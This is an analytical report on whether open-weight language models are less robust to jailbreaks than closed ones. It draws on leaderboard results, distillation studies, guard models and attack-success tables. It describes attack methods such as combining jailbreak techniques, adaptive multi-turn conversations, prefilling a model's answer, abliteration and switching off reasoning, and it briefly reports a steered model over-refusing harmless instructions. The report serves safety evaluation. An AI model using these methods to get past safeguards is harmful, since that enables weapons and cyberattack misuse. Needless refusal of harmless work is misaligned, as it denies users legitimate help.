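SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports these results and adds that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Yet the model refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. Z.ai must therefore have given it some effective safety training, by whatever method, and either chose not to cover dual-use tasks or tried and failed.

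### Whether distillation carries safeguards along

Developers of open-weight models can also distill closed models, even if the closed developer publishes nothing. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign.

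Anthropic states that distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", and repeats the point in a later help page, *Preserved thinking*. It reports no test of a distilled model to support either statement. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls on chips, so the claim needs independent evidence.

The way distillation works makes the claim plausible. The student model learns to reproduce the teacher's answers $y_i$ to the prompts $x_i$ that the distiller has chosen:

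$$\min_\theta\ -\sum_i\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

If every prompt is an ordinary programming task, the teacher model's answers contain no refusals for the student model to learn from. Anthropic says the distillation campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. Whatever the prompts, distillation cannot transfer the teacher's classifiers or account bans to the student.

Distillation can even weaken refusals that the student model already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made several families of models more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The wording of the prompt template affected how much safety the models lost. Llama 3.3 likewise became less safe when DeepSeek trained it on R1's output.

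*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to protect models against jailbreaks in many languages by distilling safe behaviour into them from OpenAI's o1-mini. The student models became easier to jailbreak, although jailbreaks succeeded on o1-mini itself only 3.1 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the students magnified the teacher's small weaknesses and lost some of their earlier safety training.

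However, training on GPT-3.5's safe answers made the distilled R1 models refuse far more often, so an open model can learn to refuse from a closed one. *SafeSteer* (2026) shows that this transfer can also be selective. Its teacher model was steered so strongly towards refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students became safer without learning this over-refusal.

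*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilling from a reasoning model roughly doubled the rate of stereotyped replies, from 4.9 to 10.5 per cent. The rate of toxic replies to harmless prompts rose only slightly, from 17.7 to 20.3 per cent, and leaks of private information fell.

A student model can sometimes acquire its teacher's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) studies this effect for refusals. In the original subliminal learning experiments, however, the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, so it is unlikely to carry Claude's refusals into Kimi or DeepSeek by accident.

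Whether a distilled model learns a closed model's refusals depends mostly on which outputs the distiller requests and keeps for training. A company can use a closed model to teach its own model the refusals it wants and leave out the rest. For example, Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics.

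Anthropic's classifiers may also keep some dangerous abilities from passing to models trained on Claude's output. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason K3 scored less than half the leading US models' average of 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench. A US official has alleged that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's public output. If so, the data would have contained few advanced hacking answers, because the classifiers block them. But K3 may just have had less training in hacking, and the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI did not examine where its abilities came from.

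Developers of closed models are now making distillation harder, which could also reduce how much safety behavior distilled models learn. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, and on its newest models the API rejects requests that alter the conversation before a piece of reasoning, because distillers had used such changes to make Claude print the reasoning. A distiller who gets only the final answers can still copy a refusal but not the reasoning behind it. In the STAR-1 experiments, training on examples without reasoning improved the smaller models' safety much less than training on examples with reasoning.

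### Open guard models

Some serving-side technology does spread, because developers also release guard models, which are classifiers that check requests and replies for harmful content. Meta has published Llama Guard since 2023. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from 2025, includes a version that checks a reply token by token as the main model writes it, much like Anthropic's output classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also from 2025, reads a policy written by its operator and reasons about whether a text violates it, an approach OpenAI also uses in its own products.

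In 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small guard model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. The Next Web reports Mistral's claim that Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size. Its size matters because a host has to run the guard on every exchange.

Guard models also help train safety into a model's weights. SafeChain used Llama Guard, which was built as a filter for deployed services, to select its training examples.

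How well a guard model works depends on whether it is used for its intended purpose. Cisco attacked gpt-oss-safeguard as if it were a chatbot, a use OpenAI advises against, and found the larger version easier to jailbreak than the ordinary gpt-oss-120b. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 12.3 per cent of the time on the guard and 7.2 per cent on the ordinary model, while attacks over several messages succeeded 78.6 and 61.2 per cent of the time. The results show a risk in using the guard for chat, but they do not measure how well it detects harmful text written by another model.

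A company that hosts an open-weight model can therefore add existing filters instead of building its own. OpenAI tells businesses using gpt-oss that they may need extra safeguards to match those on OpenAI's services. But the Kimi K3 service that Agarwal tested on Together had no filter.

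## Whether the developer predicts robustness better than openness

A public jailbreak worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro every time, while Claude Fable 5 has resisted most attacks. The cause could be that DeepSeek publishes its weights and Anthropic does not, or that the two companies train and protect their models differently. Anyone choosing a model has reason to distrust every open-weight model if openness is the cause, but if the developer matters more, a careful company's open model may be safer than a careless company's closed one.

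### Why the two are hard to separate

Statisticians usually separate two causes with a regression. For a model $m$ from developer $d$, one could write

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_m}{1-\mathrm{ASR}_m}=\alpha_{d}+\beta\,\mathrm{open}_m+\gamma^{\top}x_m+\varepsilon_m$$

The left side is the log-odds that an attack succeeds. On the right, $\alpha_d$ is the developer's baseline, $\mathrm{open}_m$ is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one, $x_m$ represents other traits such as size and release date, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the remaining variation. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of openness after accounting for the developer.

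Anthropic releases only closed models, and DeepSeek's leading models are all open-weight. If the openness coefficient $\beta$ goes up by 1 and DeepSeek's baseline goes down by 1, the regression predicts the same results for both companies, so testing more Claude and DeepSeek models would not help estimate $\beta$. Only developers that release both kinds of model, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, provide information about it.

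The developer's country causes the same difficulty. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that China has embraced open-weight models. Comparing open with closed models therefore often also means comparing Chinese with American ones.

Differences in how testers access the models add to the problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index of 56 models that rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It tests closed models through their developers' services and open ones locally, without safety classifiers. This fairly represents what an attacker would encounter, but in a regression on these scores, the estimated effect of openness would include the effect of the closed services' filters.

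### Four closed models under the same attacks

Closed models differ widely from one another in robustness. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* of July 2026, FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

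To save money, FAR.AI tested the combinations in stages. It first tried each one on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If a combination worked on at least half the requests in a domain, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to succeed on more than 75 per cent of the full set in at least one domain. The first stage should screen out few effective attacks, since a combination with a true success rate of 75 per cent would pass it about 97 per cent of the time.

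| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 chosen by hand | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the hand-made combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but none were for Fable 5 or Sol. All four models are closed, so openness explains none of this variation.

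FAR.AI also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often each service blocked them before the model could answer. The next table gives this share, averaged over two equally sized sets of requests, and the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for that domain by random search. "None" means the search found no universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
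|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39%, $102 | 1%, $307 | 1%, none | 100%, none |
| Biological | 82%, none | 99%, none | 90%, none | 100%, none |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%, $136 | 0%, $393 | 11%, none | 100%, none |
| Explosive | 0%, $164 | 0%, $316 | 8%, none | 100%, none |
| Cyber | 0%, $206 | 0%, $581 | 88%, none | 100%, none |

Gemini and Grok resisted jailbreaks in biology, the only domain where their services blocked most plain requests. This suggests that filters, rather than training, protected them there. Sol's service blocked few plain requests about chemical, nuclear or explosive weapons, yet no universal jailbreak was found in those domains. Either OpenAI's training made the model robust, or a later filter blocked its answers. Fable 5's service blocked everything at the first step, so its perfect record is little evidence of how well Anthropic trained the model.

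SpaceXAI probably improved its protection in biology between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Expert-guided testing found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. Judge error could also produce a count of zero, because FAR.AI's automatic judges missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks in a hand-labelled sample. At that rate, an attack that always worked would score only 67 per cent, too low to count as universal. But the ten found in Grok 4.3 show that the judges could detect such attacks. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

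### What the cost estimates mean

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is FAR.AI's spending on the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700. For Gemini, $278 times 18 gives about $5,000. These averages do not describe an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and stops after finding it, so FAR.AI also used a second method, which produced the costs in the domain table:

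$$\text{cost}\approx c\,\big[8+s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{N}{W}\times R$$

Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt, and $s$ is the average chance that a combination passes a first screen of eight requests. The attacker then needs 103 requests in all to confirm that the combination is universal. $N$ is the number of combinations tested, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both steps. $R$ is at least 1 and raises the cost when successful combinations are near-copies of each other.

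The two methods can rank domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch article, puts Grok's cost in cyber at $24 by the simple average, the lowest of any domain. By the second method it is $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok failed. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on one idea, and the simple average counts each one as a separate discovery.

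If a search finds nothing, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then uses the largest $W$ reasonably compatible with finding nothing. If each random combination has a chance $p$ of being universal, the chance that all 1,000 fail is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

This equals 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.3 per cent. FAR.AI can therefore be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.3 per cent of such combinations are universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Sol. The rates for Gemini and Grok were 1.8 and 6.3 per cent, so random sampling cannot explain the difference.

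The bound of over $14,000 follows from this calculation, so it depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 and again found nothing, the bound would be about ten times as high for the same models. The bound also applies to the average attacker. If 0.3 per cent of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26 per cent chance of finding one in the first hundred. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies might do much better. AISI's experts, who could adapt their attacks, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its launch.

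### Eight open-weight models in long conversations

Open-weight models vary just as widely. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight of them for Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts. They also held about 500 conversations with each model, usually five to ten turns long, in which an attacking model adapted to the replies.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | ASR, single prompt | ASR, conversation |
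|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 1 billion | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21 billion | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 106 billion | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 14 billion | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 32 billion | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 70 billion | 16.70% | 87.02% |
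| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 123 billion | 21.97% | 92.78% |

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the variation to developers' priorities, and credit Google's attention to safety for Gemma's result. Gemma's small size is a plausible alternative explanation. A model with one billion parameters may lose track of a long conversation or write nothing useful, and either would look like resistance. Gemma did slightly worse than the average of 13.11 per cent on single prompts, which fits the size explanation better than unusually strong safety training.

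Across the eight models, the rank correlation between size and attack success in conversation is 0.62, so larger models tended to do worse. With only eight models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. *The Small Model Cliff* (2026), by the security company F5, found the opposite within one family, Alibaba's Qwen3.5. F5 tested eight models with between 0.8 and 397 billion parameters. The two smallest scored below 2 on its security index, and the largest scored 92.37. Knowing only the developer would therefore have been almost no help in predicting how secure each model was.

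The scores also depend heavily on the test. Cisco's separate test of gpt-oss-20b produced success rates about twice those in the table. Chang and colleagues used an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, both to run the conversations and to judge them, so small differences between developers mean little.

The study included no closed models, but long conversations can defeat those too. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports a later Cisco test in which researchers bypassed major chatbots' safety filters within five turns. The success rate reached 88 per cent, and no model resisted completely.

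### One prompt on 23 models

In September 2026 a single researcher published a comparison of 23 models from seven companies. It used one jailbreak prompt and 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. A judge model scored how much harmful help each reply gave, and only replies with the highest possible score counted as successful jailbreaks. The researcher tested most models with reasoning both off and on.

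| Model | Weights | ASR, reasoning off | ASR, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Open | Near 100% | Not tested |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Open | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Open | About 20% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Closed | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Closed | 0% | 0% |

Meta's two models fit the idea that openness reduces robustness, but they differ in other ways too. Muse Spark is newer, and its service returned nothing for 114 of the 179 jailbroken requests with reasoning off and for all 179 with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the other 65 requests passed the visible filter, but none succeeded. This suggests that Meta's training also improved, although a service can make a filtered request look like an ordinary refusal.

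Anthropic's and Moonshot's results show that robustness can change a lot while openness stays the same. Claude's score went from 100 per cent to zero between two closed models. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored zero, although its service blocked none of the requests outright, so training probably explains part of that result. Kimi K3 did much better than K2.5, and both are open-weight.

Google's closed models were more vulnerable than Kimi K3. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests with reasoning off and 19 with it on. Reasoning did not protect Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model used it to add harmful detail. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash was more robust but still gave some fully harmful answers.

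A single prompt is a poor basis for ranking companies. Grok 4.5 gave only one partly harmful answer in this test, yet it was the weakest of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The researcher also began telling companies about the prompt in September 2025, so some may have trained newer models or filters to recognise it. Comparing each of the two Kimi models with reasoning off and on is more informative, because the model's weights stayed the same.

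### Comparing developers that release both kinds

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a useful pair of Chinese models, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's closed Doubao 1.8. They ran 30 attacks on 100 harmful requests. The table shows their results alongside other figures for each developer.

| Developer | Open-weight model | Closed model | What is comparable |
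|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b: 9.1% ASR, average of 30 attacks | GPT-5.1: 29.5%, same attacks | Both models, apart from possible filters on GPT-5.1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: near 100% with one prompt | Muse Spark 1.1: 0% with the same prompt | Only partly, because age and filtering also differ |
| Google | Gemma 3 1B: 25.86% in conversations | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 18 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 tries | Not comparable: different tests and sizes |
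| Alibaba | Qwen3-VL: 66.6% unsafe replies under attack | – | Comparable with Doubao 1.8 |
| ByteDance | – | Doubao 1.8: 68.6% unsafe replies under attack | Comparable with Qwen3-VL |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: about 20% with one prompt, 0% with reasoning | – | Comparable with Meta's models on the same prompt |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro: near 100% with one prompt | – | Comparable with Meta's models on the same prompt |
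| Anthropic | – | Claude Fable 5: 0 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 tries | Comparable with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 |
| SpaceXAI | – | Grok 4.5: 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 tries | Comparable with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 |

OpenAI offers the best pair of open and closed models to compare. The *Jailbreak Foundry* figures in its row favour the open model, and OpenAI's own jailbreak tests and CAISI's 2025 comparison put gpt-oss close to closed American models. For OpenAI, openness seems to have reduced robustness to prompt attacks little, if at all, in 2025. The evidence is a weaker guide to its newest closed models, which are over a year younger than gpt-oss.

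Meta's pair points the other way, and Google's is inconclusive. Even perfect tests of all three companies would be weak evidence, because the three pairs would all point the same way a quarter of the time if openness made no difference. A regression with developer effects needs more companies that release both open and closed models. With six, chance would produce full agreement only about 3 per cent of the time. The two models in each pair should also be similar in size and age, and testers should run both without filters.

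Broader rankings still tend to put open models near the bottom. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models fared worst as autonomous agents. In a November 2026 contest on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attackers broke OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3 per cent of attempts, the lowest rate among 24 models, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight family, in 11.4 per cent, the highest. Openness is therefore a useful warning sign when a buyer knows nothing else about a model, but such rankings cannot show whether openness causes the weakness.

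The leading closed models also still differ in robustness. On Gray Swan's tests of chemical and biological misuse, single attempts broke GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4 and 2.9 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. In August, F5 (2026) ranked one closed model, Claude Fable 5, as the most secure and another, Grok 4.5, as the least.

### Country, effort, age and reasoning

In Ma and colleagues' results, the developer's country predicts a model's safety under attack better than openness does. Under attack, 54.3 per cent of GPT-5.2's replies were safe, compared with 46.4 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 41.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Of the two Chinese models, the open one scored 33.4 per cent and the closed one 31.4 per cent. The American models averaged about 15 points more than the Chinese ones, while the four closed models averaged only 10 points more than the open one.

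The labels behind these figures may be inaccurate, however. The judge classed 80.8 per cent of GPT-5.2's replies as refusals but only 54.3 per cent as safe, so it must have labelled at least a quarter of all replies as both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues note that a reply can begin with a refusal and then give harmful help, but errors by the judge would produce the same pattern.

A developer's country also predicts robustness poorly in other studies. In Cisco's open-model study, the French Mistral Large 2 and the American Llama 3.3 did worse against multi-turn attacks than the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.5-Air. Grok and Gemini, the two weak models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, are both American.

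A company's effort on safety is a more convincing explanation. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results on its leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered defences, and says other developers could copy those defences from public descriptions. AISI also thinks companies' effort matters most. But neither organisation measures effort independently, and if testers infer effort from robustness, they can't then use it to explain robustness.

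Chang and colleagues provide rough independent evidence that the developer matters. They write that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps against malicious fine-tuning when they released their models, while the technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security. Conversational attacks succeeded on average 52 per cent of the time against the first group and 86 per cent against the second. Meta's Llama 3.3 is a large exception, at 87 per cent, and the very small Gemma model lowers the first group's average. What a company publishes about safety may predict robustness better than its country does, but eight models are too few to establish that.

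Newer models are often more robust, as newer Claude and Kimi models were in the 23-model test, but not always. Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3 under random search, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was vulnerable to a jailbreak written for its predecessor. Release date may matter mainly because companies have had more time to work on robustness before releasing newer models.

Reasoning ability has the clearest effect on robustness, but only in some models. Turning reasoning on, with the same weights, cut the attack success rate against Kimi K2.5 by 76 percentage points but did not make Gemini 2.5 Pro more robust. A model can use reasoning to recognise an attack or to answer it more thoroughly, probably depending on how the developer trained it. General ability predicts robustness even less well, as AISI's competition data showed.

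### When attackers can change the model

All these comparisons involve attackers who can only send prompts, and against them the developer can make a large difference to robustness. That difference shrinks as attackers gain control over the model, because methods such as abliteration and fine-tuning work on models from both careful and careless companies. Even gpt-oss-120b, which resisted many prefills, lost nearly all its refusals after abliteration.

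Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost every direct request but complied once FAR.AI wrote the start of its answers. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that the same short text worked in every threat domain tested. Whoever runs an open model can also turn off its reasoning. With the prompt from the 23-model test, attackers could raise their success rate on Kimi K3 from zero to about 20 per cent by doing so.

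A single value of $\beta$ therefore cannot describe the effect of openness. The effect may be near zero for prompt attacks on two models that one company trained with equal care, and very large for attacks on the weights, which outsiders cannot normally attempt on a closed model. This difference does not show that closed weights are inherently tougher, because closed models that customers could fine-tune also lost their refusals easily.

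Time adds to the difference, because nobody can patch released weights, as Struppek and colleagues point out. If $A(t)$ is the set of attacks known at time $t$, an attacker can choose the best of them and reach a success rate of

$$\max_{a\in A(t)}\mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

This number can only stay the same or rise for a fixed copy of the weights as people discover more attacks, but on a closed service it can also fall.
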